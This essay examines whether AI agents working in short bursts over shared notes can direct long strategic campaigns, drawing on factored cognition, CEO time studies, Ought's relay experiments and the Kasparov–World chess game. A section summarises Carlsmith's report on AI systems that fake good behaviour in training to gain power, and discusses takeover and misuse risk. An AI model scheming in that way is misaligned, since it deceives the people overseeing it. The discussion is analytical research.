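Ought, a non-profit research organisation, developed the idea into factored cognition, the hypothesis that many small contributions from people who don't know the big picture can together solve difficult problems. In a thought experiment from Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have 15 minutes for a question and up to 100 fast copies of yourself to help, each with 15 minutes of their own. Together you do about 25 hours of thinking. If each copy also has 100 copies, the total rises to about 2,500 hours, more than a work-year, although no one thinks for longer than 15 minutes.

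In the working version that Ought (2018) describes, each worker gets one question, a scratchpad and a budget to divide among sub-questions. Workers can pass on a reference to a long document instead of copying it. They see nothing else, so no one can build up hidden knowledge. A short burst of reasoning likewise depends on its notes.

Suppose the scheduling company loses a hospital customer in month nine and must decide whether to leave the hospital market. The first worker can't answer this in 15 minutes, so she asks three others why the hospital cancelled, how many more hospitals are likely to leave, and whether the cash will last until engineers have repaired the product. The second question is still too big for one worker, so the person who receives it assigns each of the eleven remaining hospitals to someone different, who reads its contract and recent complaints. They find that two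 of the eleven look likely to leave. The other two workers report that the hospital cancelled because of repeated crashes, and that the cash will last if the company loses no more than three hospitals in all. The first worker can now recommend staying in the market and repairing the product, without anyone having read the whole file.

The quality of the answer depends on the questions, though, and nobody in this tree asked whether schools would be a better business than hospitals. Ought's remedy is to ask first, "What approach should we take to this question?", and then to follow the approach chosen. A worker given that question might suggest comparing the profits from all three markets before looking at any one hospital. A larger budget for this first question might change the approach completely. Workers can also go up another level and ask how to look for good approaches.

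The hypothesis applies directly to top-level planning, because choosing the aim becomes one more question for short-lived workers to divide. Ought points out that a tree of such workers can, in principle, carry out any computation. So if the tree fails on a problem, the workers could have carried out the right procedure but couldn't find it between them in short tasks. The case for running a campaign this way therefore depends almost entirely on showing that such workers can do the planning.

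Ought also identifies problems that look especially hard for factored cognition, such as exercises halfway through a maths textbook. Someone who reaches one has usually solved many easier exercises and built up concepts along the way. Workers with 15 minutes each would need a written substitute for that gradual learning, and Ought was not sure how to provide one. A chief executive may come to understand her market in the same way over nine months, which is close to Newman's point about small insights.

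More workers might make up for some of this, but the total thinking time could be enormous. A reader asked Christiano what people could achieve if each had one day and could put ten questions to the next level, with ten levels in all. Christiano guessed that a group starting with no calculus might get about as far as general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. A full tree of that size would take about 1.1 billion days of thought. Even if Christiano's guess is right, strategic planning could still be irreducible in the weak sense for a company with five months of cash left.

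Ought hoped to avoid most of the work by training AI models to imitate whole branches of the tree. This might also make the system less capable. Christiano suspected that an AI that only predicts what a person would say after such consultations would probably be less capable than the underlying prediction system.

A campaign adds a difficulty because a tree covers one question at one moment, and circumstances change. If a lender withdraws in month ten, the company needs to notice that its decision to stay relied on the old cash forecast, but it doesn't need to ask again why the hospital cancelled. The notes therefore have to record what each answer depends on. Otherwise the next burst must either repeat the whole inquiry or rely on a conclusion whose assumptions no longer hold.

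### Rewarding only the next step

A system could also direct a long campaign without caring how it ends. Joe Carlsmith describes such a case in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and have no idea how. Your AI can work out a plan and suggest new steps as circumstances change, but it cares only about the reward you give for its immediate suggestion, and it can't seize control of the rewards. If you can recognise good next steps, its best way to earn reward may be to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars.

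Carlsmith comments that this AI may be best understood as a succession of agents, each concerned with a very short period. His comment is about the system's goals rather than its memory, so it doesn't establish that strategy can run in short bursts over notes. The user is present throughout. If the user can judge the AI's suggestions only because they have followed the business all year, the user is the continuous planner and the AI is an adviser. For short bursts to direct the campaign on their own, whoever judges the suggestions would also have to work from notes.

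Everything then depends on whether someone can recognise a good next step without being able to think of it. They clearly can for some steps. If the AI suggests a repair for the crashing software, the company can run the software and see whether it still crashes. But if the AI suggests leaving the schools market, revenue will fall in the first few months whether the advice is good or bad. To judge the advice in advance, the chief executive has to estimate what the engineers will do with the time they save and whether the hospitals will stay, which is much of the work of making the plan herself.

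A good explanation can reduce that work. The AI might point out that schools take up 40% of the support staff's time but bring in 15% of the revenue. The chief executive may never have thought to compare those figures, but she can check them in an hour. The premise is plausible whenever the case for a step is easier to check than to find. It is much less plausible when a step helps only if several later ones succeed, since she would have to judge those too. This fits Greenblatt's results, in which agents got furthest where tests could show whether the last change had helped.

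Carlsmith acknowledges that some tasks may be too hard for people to supervise, and that systems trained directly on long-term goals may do better. Developers may also fail to build a system that cares only about the short term, and somebody could easily make a powerful one pursue long-term goals dangerously. But he thinks a mistaken judge would usually get plans that look good and don't work, rather than plans for an AI takeover. This limits the risk of takeover but not of misuse, since a malicious user who could recognise good steps towards a harmful goal would not need to devise them.

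## Why might strategy need one planner who holds the whole project?

The case for short bursts depends on being able to pass on what was learned in each one. Steve Newman doubts that this is possible. In his essay for Second Thoughts, he says that working on one piece of a large software project gives him, besides the finished code, a slightly deeper understanding of the problem, some new knowledge of the existing program, and perhaps a handy trick for testing it. He thinks a series of separate agents could never combine these small insights.

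Good notes would answer part of this, since Cotra's agents write down what they learn before they stop. Notes can also keep a running total of weak signals, as long as the signals all relate to a question someone has already asked. Newman's insights are harder to record because nobody yet knows what they are relevant to. Suppose one engineer at the scheduling company notices that hospitals copy their rotas into a spreadsheet every night, another that schools rarely open the calendar, and a salesman that shops keep asking about payroll. A planner who knew all three things might realise that customers mainly want a record of hours worked. But the engineer who saw the spreadsheets was fixing a crash and had no reason to mention them in the crash report.

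### Skills that only large projects require

Newman compares two of his own projects. In 2005 he and two friends spent about four months (roughly one person-year of work) building Writely, an online word processor that later became Google Docs. Newman wrote the server that stored the documents, Claudia Carpenter designed the toolbar, and Sam Schillace built the web page that connected the parts. Some of the work was difficult, such as merging changes when several people edited a document at once. But they could easily keep the entire system in their heads, so they fixed problems as they came up and put off many others.

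Scalyr, the log-search company, took about a hundred times as much work, and Newman says he could not have built it in 2005. Its software ran on thousands of servers, and fixing faults one by one would have been unsustainable. The engineers had to look at a month's faults together, spot a pattern and find one safe change that would prevent a whole category of them. Keeping the system fast also took judgement. A search had to spread across thousands of servers and finish in a fraction of a second, and a minor code change could slow it down. To find the cause, the engineers had to choose a few points at which to collect data, because they could not have managed data from everywhere. Newman thinks small projects rarely need such skills and don't necessarily teach them.

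If so, the reused-skills argument fails, because an agent that has mastered short projects still has a lot to learn about long ones. Newman adds that some habits that worked at Writely would have got in the way at Scalyr, because a team can put off its problems for four months without much harm, but not for ten years.

Two projects by one person can't show that size made the difference, though, because Scalyr also had dozens of engineers, paying customers and a harder technical problem. Newman traces his ability to two sources. He learned part of it on large projects at Google and took it with him to a new company. An AI developer could in principle train a model in skills like these, and every burst would then have them. Newman learned the rest from years of work on Scalyr's own system. A newcomer would lack that project-specific knowledge, so only this part of his ability is a reason to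 keep the same planner.

Even a planner with such knowledge may not hold the whole project. Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who went from ordinary research to something like leading a technical team. Lambert has to keep more and more context in his head, but whole teams now coordinate work that one or two people used to manage, and he moves between problems to wherever the risk is greatest. To do that, he needs to know enough about every part to tell which one is in trouble, but he doesn't need to know each part fully. Good notes might come closer to supplying this limited knowledge than a full understanding of the project.

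Newman concludes that AI won't fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years or more. When he wrote, models completed two-hour tasks about half the time. Reaching 100 person-years from there takes about 16 doublings, which would take until about the beginning of 2035 at seven months per doubling, or until the early 2030s at four months. This estimate treats the combined labour of dozens of people as one long task. Scalyr's engineers worked for ten years, so no single thread of the work was longer than about 20,000 hours, a tenth of the total. Reaching 20,000 hours takes about three fewer doublings, which brings the date forward by nearly two years at seven months each. If one planner can hand the thread to another, the necessary length is shorter still.

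A reader who does research on language models replied that Newman might be right about software but that AI research is easier to automate. The reader said that an average project in their experience lasts three or four months, that even a major one rarely lasts more than nine, and that the few longer ones, such as GPT-4, are easy to divide. The reader expected that by 2028 AI would be able to do the sort of project that a company now gives two or three researchers for three to six months. Someone would still have to choose the projects. A laboratory that runs thirty short projects in three years needs reasons for the order it does them in, and for dropping planned projects when an earlier one fails.

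### Whether a newcomer could take over

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, an essay predicting that language models will stall well short of general intelligence, attributes the difficulty to the models themselves. He says that genuine agency requires staying on target "across long inferential distances", which means keeping to an aim even after the task has become very complex compared with the patterns the agent memorised at the start. In March 2025 he saw little sign of this. Programming agents broke down once the code was complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. He thought newer models got a little further before failing only because they had memorised more patterns.

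In the comments under *A Bear Case*, one reader proposed a test of which long tasks a model might manage. In the test, an employer fires Alice without warning partway through a task and replaces her with Bob, a capable generalist. If Bob can carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a quick look at her notes and work, the task is "tag-team-able". The reader expected future models to do such tasks regardless of length, but thought that this would not be enough to transform the world.

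The same reader explained why many tasks would fail the test. Anyone building a company or a large system collects many connected ideas about who does what, what the software can't do and which decisions rule out others. None of this is on the internet, so the model can't have learned it in training and has to work from its context window. People take in this material more slowly than models at first, but they keep getting better at it for weeks or months.

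The number of possible connections between facts grows faster than the number of facts. Thirty facts make 435 pairs, and three hundred make 44,850. Most of the pairs don't matter, but a planner has to know which ones do. Suppose the chief executive promised a hospital a feature, only one engineer can build it, and that engineer wants to leave. Each fact seems harmless in its own file, but together they put the promise at risk. *Long context*, a page of technical notes, warns that models handle some questions badly when the text is long, because the answer depends on inferences from all of it. Its examples include what to work on first and which assumptions nobody has stated, both questions for a top-level planner. But the page recommends agents as the better approach, so the problem it describes counts against putting a whole project into one window at least as much as against working in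 bursts.

The test result depends on Alice's notes as well as her task, so Bob might fail because she wrote things down badly. The test also leaves "quick" undefined. A more useful version would count the days until Bob decides as well as Alice did. Suppose he would need two days in month two of the company rescue and fifteen in month nine. With a new planner every twenty working days, the relay could spend 90% of its time running the company in month two but only 25% in month nine. That would be evidence for the weak sense of irreducible, but not for the strong sense, which would require Bob never to catch up.

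Ruthenis replied that a task might be easy to hand over if Alice knew exactly which information to keep, but she may not know that while she is doing it. Working it out may require the understanding of the whole project that the notes were meant to replace. At Scalyr, a planner writing a two-page handoff in the first year might reasonably have left out the minor detail that later became the company's strategy.

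A full log would have preserved the detail, but only a planner with some reason to look for it would have found it. One remedy is to use an occasional burst to reread the old record and look for what everyone has overlooked. If reading takes a fiftieth of the time the work took, a year's record of 2,000 hours takes 40 hours to reread, which is practical once or twice a year. Given the warning in *Long context*, models would probably do this badly from one enormous text. They might do better by reading it in parts, though a part can look unimportant until the reader has seen the others. A continuous planner has some of the same trouble, because she also forgets details that seemed minor when she first saw them.

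Another commenter in the thread expected training on many varied tasks to keep improving agents' general ability to pursue long projects, whereas Ruthenis expected more training to extend agents' range only slightly and to require steeply rising amounts of computing power. The commenter thought AI would probably "solve" software engineering within a few years, and doubted that the tag-team distinction mattered much, since tasks that pass the test might already be enough to speed up AI research considerably.

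The evidence on length so far favours the commenter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models when Ruthenis wrote. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, was about 12 hours. That is a large increase, although it doesn't show how much computing each gain took. Ruthenis had also objected that METR's tasks were cleaner than real work. Greenblatt's trials at Redwood Research used much larger projects, and his agents did months of useful work but often chose their priorities badly.

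Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A programmer commenting on Newman's essay said that AI wrote over 90% of his code but that he worked no faster, because writing code was a small part of his job. The forecast also requires less of AI than the word "solve" suggests. The commenter meant that a leading AI company could replace teams of engineers led by a scientist with teams of AIs led by a scientist, so a person would still do the top-level planning even if the forecast came true in full.

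### Who divides the problem?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to dividing thought among people who each see only part of a problem. He calls Christiano's HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to fail much as real ones do. Before anyone can delegate a problem, someone has to split it sensibly, and that may take most of the understanding needed to solve it. A person who has only a few minutes and can't see the whole problem is badly placed to split it.

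An engineer supported this view with experience of ten-person design teams. The members had to keep explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the same material. The best fix for a laser problem might be a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone saw that the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's needs. The engineer expected that replacing the ten with a hundred people, each working a tenth of the time, would ruin the project. At the scheduling company, a worker told to stop the crashes might repair the faulty module at great expense, whereas someone with a wider view would remove it because only the schools used it.

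Wentworth also expects reports to spread through such a system because they are persuasive, whether or not they are true. A worker far down the tree sends up an urgent warning with a plausible argument, the next person passes it on, and the warnings that reach the top are the ones people found hardest to ignore. This could happen without any bad intentions, and it could happen in a relay too. Each burst involves selecting what to keep, and a dramatic claim that a customer is about to leave may outlast a dull table showing that the customer renewed its contract. Keeping the evidence beside each claim would make it possible to check the claim in a later burst.

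Defenders reply that AI workers would avoid many of the problems that harm human organisations. Copies of one model don't compete for promotion, and once a developer has worked out a good procedure for cooperating, every copy can use it without extra work. Wentworth answers that rivalry isn't the main problem. He worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly shared the same aims, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He accepts that reusing one procedure is a real advantage, but thinks anyone relying on it should test it on people now.

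Another reply, from the discussion of Ruthenis's essay, is that bureaucracies keep much of modern life running and people mainly notice their failures. On this view, the bureaucracies that work have members who can ignore an unhelpful division of labour and do what is useful, and bosses who accept that the organisation couldn't function otherwise. A relay could do the same by letting any burst reopen the plan when its part no longer makes sense.

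That freedom also puts sound plans at risk. Suppose each burst has a 2% chance of overturning a sound plan for a bad reason. The chance that none of 100 bursts does so is only 13%. If two bursts must agree before the plan changes, and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 96%. Copies of the same model would often make the same mistake, so the true figure would be lower. The notes would also have to record the reasons for the plan, so that a burst can tell a division that has stopped working from one that only looks odd.

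Wentworth's objection applies more strongly to a tree of workers than to a relay. Each worker in a tree sees one question, while each planner in a relay can read the notes on the whole campaign, so a relay doesn't have to divide the planning. It still has to divide the execution, but so does a continuous planner.

### Ideas that take longer than one burst to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, asked in about 2018 whether any number of limited thinkers could add up to one deeper thinker. He was criticizing capability amplification, Christiano's plan to build stronger AI systems by combining many copies of a weaker one. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines copies of an agent that each exist for one day, starting with arithmetic and clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asks how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization,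 a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it. The one-day limit came from Christiano's training method, which needed more examples than people working for a month each could supply.

Yudkowsky grants that the agents could get there by mechanically carrying out the steps of a smarter program. But then they would resemble the person in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Yudkowsky was worried about safety, since people's good intentions can't guide the result if they don't understand what they are doing. The same worry applies to strategy, because a planner who follows a plan without understanding it can't tell when events have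 made it obsolete.

Christiano replied that his system would do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but that this was not a serious drawback. He believed that people, even with only a short time each, would "eventually converge to good enough answers". He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed because they had different views of how far thinking can be divided, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results, then run the experiment. His belief that people would converge is compatible with the weak sense of irreducible, because it sets no limit on how long converging takes.

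Yudkowsky's example implies a minimum length for a burst. If a newcomer needs three days to learn an idea the strategy depends on, a series of one-day bursts never gets to use it, however many bursts there are and however clear the notes. With five-day bursts, each planner has two days left to work. The minimum for today's models is lower than the example suggests, because each planner already knows calculus and much else. Each new planner has to learn only the ideas that the campaign itself produces. A company rescue probably produces few that take days to learn, but a long programme of original research might produce many.

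Some writers think that notes can't convey such ideas to a model at all. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring new ways of understanding. No set of notes, however well organised, would let a 15-year-old do the work she might be able to do after twenty years in a field. Those years change a person's brain. The equivalent in a language model is a change to its weights, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* equates with learning. Text in a model's context window never changes its weights, as *Are we in a continual learning overhang* explains.

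*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* describes a thought experiment in which a model is given, in its context window, the textbook for a field of science unlike anything in its training. The essay's answer to whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and add to it is "absolutely not", though it allows that a model might reproduce a small amount of learning this way. This is an opinion about an extreme case. A 15-year-old lacks the training needed to understand an expert's notes, but a relay of planners can start with experts. The argument's force depends on how much new understanding a campaign demands beyond that expertise, and rescuing a software company over two years demands much less than learning a science from nothing.

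Commenters on the essay disagreed about how long the limit will last. One argued that an agent that keeps recording and using new facts is learning, wherever it stores them. Another pointed to work from February 2026 by Sakana, an AI company, on a system that reads a document and immediately produces small adjustments to a model's weights. The author replied that neither was real continual learning. If a method like Sakana's did work when applied to a campaign's record, the system would be closer to a continuous planner than to a relay.

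Developers could also try to fit the whole campaign into one window. Understanding AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that his company could build a window of 100 million words. The article estimates that people speak about 15,000 words a day, and they presumably hear about as many, so two years would come to about 22 million words and fit easily. But that is more than twenty times what a million-token window holds, and it makes over 400 times as many pairs of tokens. Understanding AI says that using a 100-million-word window might be "stupendously expensive". A campaign may therefore be unable to afford a continuous AI planner.

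### Strong sense, weak sense or present models

Yudkowsky's argument comes closest to supporting the strong sense. If a planner can't learn a necessary idea within one burst, neither more bursts nor fuller notes will help. But this rules out only bursts below a certain length, and it does little to rule out Cotra's, which last a week or two. The argument about experts and notes would be stronger if campaigns taught lessons that no reader could learn from a written record, but so far it rests on thought experiments about whole careers and whole sciences.

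Newman, Ruthenis and Wentworth mostly give reasons for the weak sense. A full record could preserve both the hospitals' spreadsheets and Scalyr's minor detail, but the planner in a later burst would still have to find them among millions of words and see why they mattered. It would also need to know enough about the whole project to divide the work. All of this takes time, and how much depends on how fast and how well the planner reads. Tag-team failures are also reasons for the weak sense, unless Bob can never catch up.

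The overloaded context window, the fixed weights and the reliance on memorised patterns are limits of present models that would hamper an AI whether it ran the campaign in one long session or worked in bursts. They are reasons to prefer a human planner to an AI planner, but not to prefer a continuous planner to a relay. Someone who accepts all three can still think that short bursts over notes are the best way for today's AI to direct a campaign. That view becomes harder to defend if models learn to change their weights as they work, because a continuous planner would then gain something from experience that a relay would lack.

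## What do human managers and relay experiments show?

People have directed long campaigns for centuries, and their experience can provide evidence that thought experiments about replacing Alice with Bob cannot. Chief executives are a good first case because top-level planning is a large part of their job and they seldom get an uninterrupted hour for it.

### How chief executives spend their time

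For his doctoral thesis, the management researcher Henry Mintzberg watched five chief executives for a week each, as he recalls in a later book from Berrett-Koehler. BloombergQuint's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings* dates the fieldwork to 1967 and 1968. Mintzberg published the results in *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973) and summarised them in a 1975 article. Half of the executives' activities lasted less than nine minutes and only one in ten lasted more than an hour, according to *The Manager's Job*, Knowt's study notes on that article.

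Five executives are a small sample, but other researchers saw much the same pattern. OpenStax's *What do managers do to help organizations achieve top performance?* describes a study by Sproull in which managers did 58 activities a day, averaging nine minutes each. In another, by Stewart, managers went half an hour without interruption only nine times in four weeks.

The largest time diary, Porter and Nohria's *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), followed 27 chief executives of large companies day and night for 13 weeks each, recording about 60,000 hours. The executives averaged 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their working time. Associations Now's *CEOs Time-Strapped, Not Always Time-Savvy* (2018) adds that most of their chances to be alone lasted an hour or less. All of them had recently attended a workshop that Porter and Nohria ran for new chief executives, so they may not be typical.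 The executives' assistants logged the time in 15-minute blocks, which are too coarse to pick up Mintzberg's nine-minute activities, so the two studies can't show whether the job has become less fragmented.

It is also hard to tell how much of this time went on strategy. Fortune China (2018) reports that the executives spent 43% of their time on priorities they had set at the start of the quarter and 36% responding to events. But carrying out a priority involves a lot of execution, and responding to an event such as a cancelled contract may mean deciding to leave a market.

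Mintzberg also concluded that a company's strategic information is mostly in its managers' heads, because they pick it up in conversation and rarely write it down. This supports Newman's side of the dispute, since a successor with only the files would miss much of what her predecessor knew. But the finding describes what busy managers in the 1960s took the time to record, and doesn't show that a careful note-taker would have missed the rest.

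### Fragmented attention and fragmented memory

A chief executive starts each nine-minute stretch with her own memory as well as any notes, so these diaries aren't evidence that people already run strategy in short bursts of reasoning over notes. Suppose the head of the scheduling company talks to her finance director about a loan on Tuesday, spends Wednesday on other things and comes back to the loan on Thursday. She remembers without notes that the finance director hesitated before giving a figure, and an engineer's remark on Wednesday may have changed how she interprets the hesitation.

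The diaries show that people can hold the top job without long stretches of unbroken thought, but not that they can do it without memory. Nor do they show that fragmentation is harmless, because none of these studies compared the quality of the executives' strategies. Since the executives worked in short episodes, the case for a continuous planner has to rest on what the planner remembers between them.

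### Programmers in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran an experiment in which players could not rely on memory of earlier work. It recruited 103 volunteer programmers to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, using a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Then a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could check.

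Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report that players started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The low solve rate partly reflects limited time, since players spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, and 15 of the problems never had more than five players. A lone programmer stopped at the same point would often have failed too. The total comes to twelve hours of work per solved problem, but that includes the time spent on the 36 unsolved ones.

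In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem for nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but a mistake in one line of the code was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the mathematics and a fairly large program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. On another problem, players came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer after 13 attempts. They solved a third by quickly building on each other's work.

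A player who commented on the write-up sometimes opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that needed no knowledge of the whole project, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Tracking down a bug usually required that wider knowledge. To reduce the reading, players labelled their notes to show what a newcomer could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of programming. A reader suggested assigning one player in every few only to organise the notes.

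Goldhaber and Evans also cite an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from experimenting. This is a problem for a relay of planners, who need to know the reasons for the plan. A planner could reduce the risk by marking which reasons are established and which are guesses.

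The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person at puzzles of this kind. They had not run a controlled comparison, and players might have improved with practice. When a reader asked what the result meant for factored cognition in general, one organiser replied that there wasn't much to conclude, since the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the trouble.

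The result is even weaker evidence about bursts as long as Cotra's. Reading notes for ten minutes uses up a ten-minute turn but only 0.2% of an 80-hour one. The aim of each puzzle was also fixed, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth solving. The relay does show that people can make real progress from notes alone, but get stuck when the next step requires more understanding than they can rebuild in one turn.

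The player who ran out of reading time also compared the relay to returning to your own project after a break. Without the right notes, the player said, you lose time working out what you did before. Human memory fades, so a chief executive who returns to a neglected problem after three months is partly in the position of a newcomer. Another reader asked how dividing work among several people differs from dividing it among one person's sessions. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same notes after the same gap, where one group is the original workers and the other is new people. The difference in their results would measure how much the original workers remembered that the notes left out. The diaries can't be used to measure this because the same people always came back, and the relay can't because it had no returning players for comparison.

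### Judging an argument one step at a time

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert argued for it using smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant judged one step without seeing the other steps, and at least four people judged every step. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

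Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, using 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the fullest version of the arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method classified 69% correctly. It accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the scoring rule for that result after seeing the data. Another reasonable rule gave 59% on the same version, and a third gave 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle in its current form.

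Under the rule Ought used to study the errors, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of these, judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. It seemed plausible because the supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but only through remarks scattered across the text, which no short quotation could capture. A planner who knows the scheduling company only from monthly summaries could make the same kind of mistake. The notes could mislead the planner without containing a false sentence, for example by mentioning three angry hospitals and leaving out the nine contented ones.

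The experiment only partly tests dividing up thought, because an expert who had read the whole review decided how to break up the argument. Wentworth expected that to be the hardest part. The judges checked the resulting structure and still found this difficult.

### Kasparov against the World

A far larger group managed a plan lasting four months. On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anybody who wanted to vote. He made a move every other day. Four young players, appointed by Microsoft as coaches, then each recommended a reply, and the public had 18 hours to vote. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he called it the greatest game in the history of chess, and for much of it he couldn't tell who was ahead.

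Most voters did little of the analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95% saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest gathered on a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 people did regular analysis. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, worked closely with them. According to Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, she kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, the replies to them and the best arguments for and against each line. The tree saved people from repeating work and gave them a shared basis for voting. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move Krush recommended, even when the other three coaches disagreed.

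Kasparov said that he had really been playing Krush's management company, Smart Chess. Krush rejected this, and her own account partly supports her. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how she found the surprising tenth move and studied it for more than a week before proposing it. But the idea for move 15 came from the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman, and an e-mail from the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman persuaded her to look harder at the move she recommended next. Nielsen thinks she chose better than some stronger players because she knew more of what others had found. So a few dozen people supplied most of the ideas, and Krush did much of the work of combining them into one plan. A voter who commented on Nielsen's essay had stopped reading the other coaches by about move 18 because it was obvious whose move would win the vote.

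The World's play got much worse when the voters stopped following that plan. At move 51 the analysts' choice narrowly lost the vote, amid claims of ballot-stuffing. At move 52 the advice of two other coaches prevailed over Krush's, and the World lost valuable time on the board. Two moves later it made the mistake that, according to Marko and Haworth, lost the game in theory. At move 58 Kasparov's move reached Krush late, her reply missed the website's deadline, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. One game can't prove that coordination made the difference, because the endgame had also become extremely hard.

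Chess suits a relay unusually well because the board shows nearly everything about the past that matters, which makes it close to a sufficient summary in the theory of notes. Someone who joins at move 30 needs to know little else, apart from such things as whether a player may still castle and which positions have already occurred. Krush's analysis tree was still valuable because it contained the results of earlier thinking. A newcomer with only the board could in principle have redone that analysis, but not in 18 hours. A planner's notes therefore have to preserve conclusions as well as facts, even when a reader with unlimited time would need only the facts.

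The analysts had their own memories as well as the tree, because Krush and many of the others had followed the game from the start and the rules let them keep everything they remembered. The match therefore shows a continuous group working with excellent shared notes, which is quite different from a series of planners who have only notes.

### Replacing the leader

*CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) combined 60 samples covering 13,578 real handoffs between chief executives. On average, performance fell in the short term, but succession had no significant direct effect in the long term. Successors from inside the company changed its strategy less and improved its long-term performance, while outsiders changed it more and long-term performance suffered.

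This looks like temporary harm from losing one planner's knowledge, and the harm is smaller when the successor already knows the company. But a company in trouble is more likely to replace its chief executive, and more likely to look outside for the new one, so poor results after the change may have causes that came before it. If those earlier causes fully explained the poor results, we would expect worse results after forced departures than after voluntary ones. Schepker and colleagues found no such relationship. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies often present a dismissal as a retirement. An average long-term effect near zero could also hide losses of knowledge that better leadership offset.

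Studying sudden illnesses avoids part of this selection problem. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to study what happened when chief executives went into hospital. They compared each firm with itself under the same chief executive, so the result could not come from differences in which leader works for which firm. The absences significantly affected profitability and investment, but absences of other senior executives had no similar effect. An earlier working paper by Bennedsen and colleagues (2010) similarly found that performance fell when chief executives died, but not when board members did.

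Somebody at these firms presumably had the files and knew the business, but still couldn't fully make up for the missing leader. The loss of the leader's memory is only one possible reason. A deputy may know what to do but lack the authority to do it. Many of the firms were small or medium-sized, where the chief executive probably also deals with the biggest customers, which is execution rather than strategy. An illness also leaves no time for a proper handoff. The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people, where much of what matters may never get written down. It was also larger for younger chief executives, which would be unexpected if years of accumulated knowledge were the main thing a firm lost.

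### Where AI agents differ from people

In the human cases where a campaign held together, somebody always remembered more than the notes contained. Chief executives return to problems they have already worked on. Krush and her fellow analysts followed one game for four months. Even after a succession, the new leader can ask the finance director why the company turned down a merger three years ago. A relay of AI agents may have nobody like that to ask, because every worker on the project may also start from the notes. The recovery of companies after a change of leader is therefore an optimistic guide to how well a notes-only relay would do.

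The ten-minute relay understates how well AI agents would do in a relay. An AI agent could read the ten-page document that used up a player's turn in seconds, then use the remaining time to search the program for the faulty line. Its saved text would also include the kind of conversation that Mintzberg's managers kept only in their heads. Krush had to find good moves and then persuade thousands of strangers to vote for them, whereas a planner in a relay that acts on one agent's decision at a time would only need to find good moves and explain its reasoning clearly to the next planner.

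Identical copies share blind spots, so they lack the variety of a group of people. Ought asked several judges about each step, hoping that they would make different mistakes, and each programmer in a chain of 41 may notice a bug that the others missed. Speelman's and Khalifman's suggestions helped Krush because the two saw things on the board that she had not. A relay could get some of that variety by using several different models, but then planners would hand over to others that read the notes differently.

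The human evidence is thinnest for the kind of relay Cotra proposes. Ought's programmers had only notes, but they worked for ten minutes at a time. Company leaders stay for years and can ask colleagues who remember what came before. None of these studies tested capable planners who each worked for a week or two with good notes and nobody to ask.

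## In controlled tests, do AI agents fail at planning or at carrying out plans?

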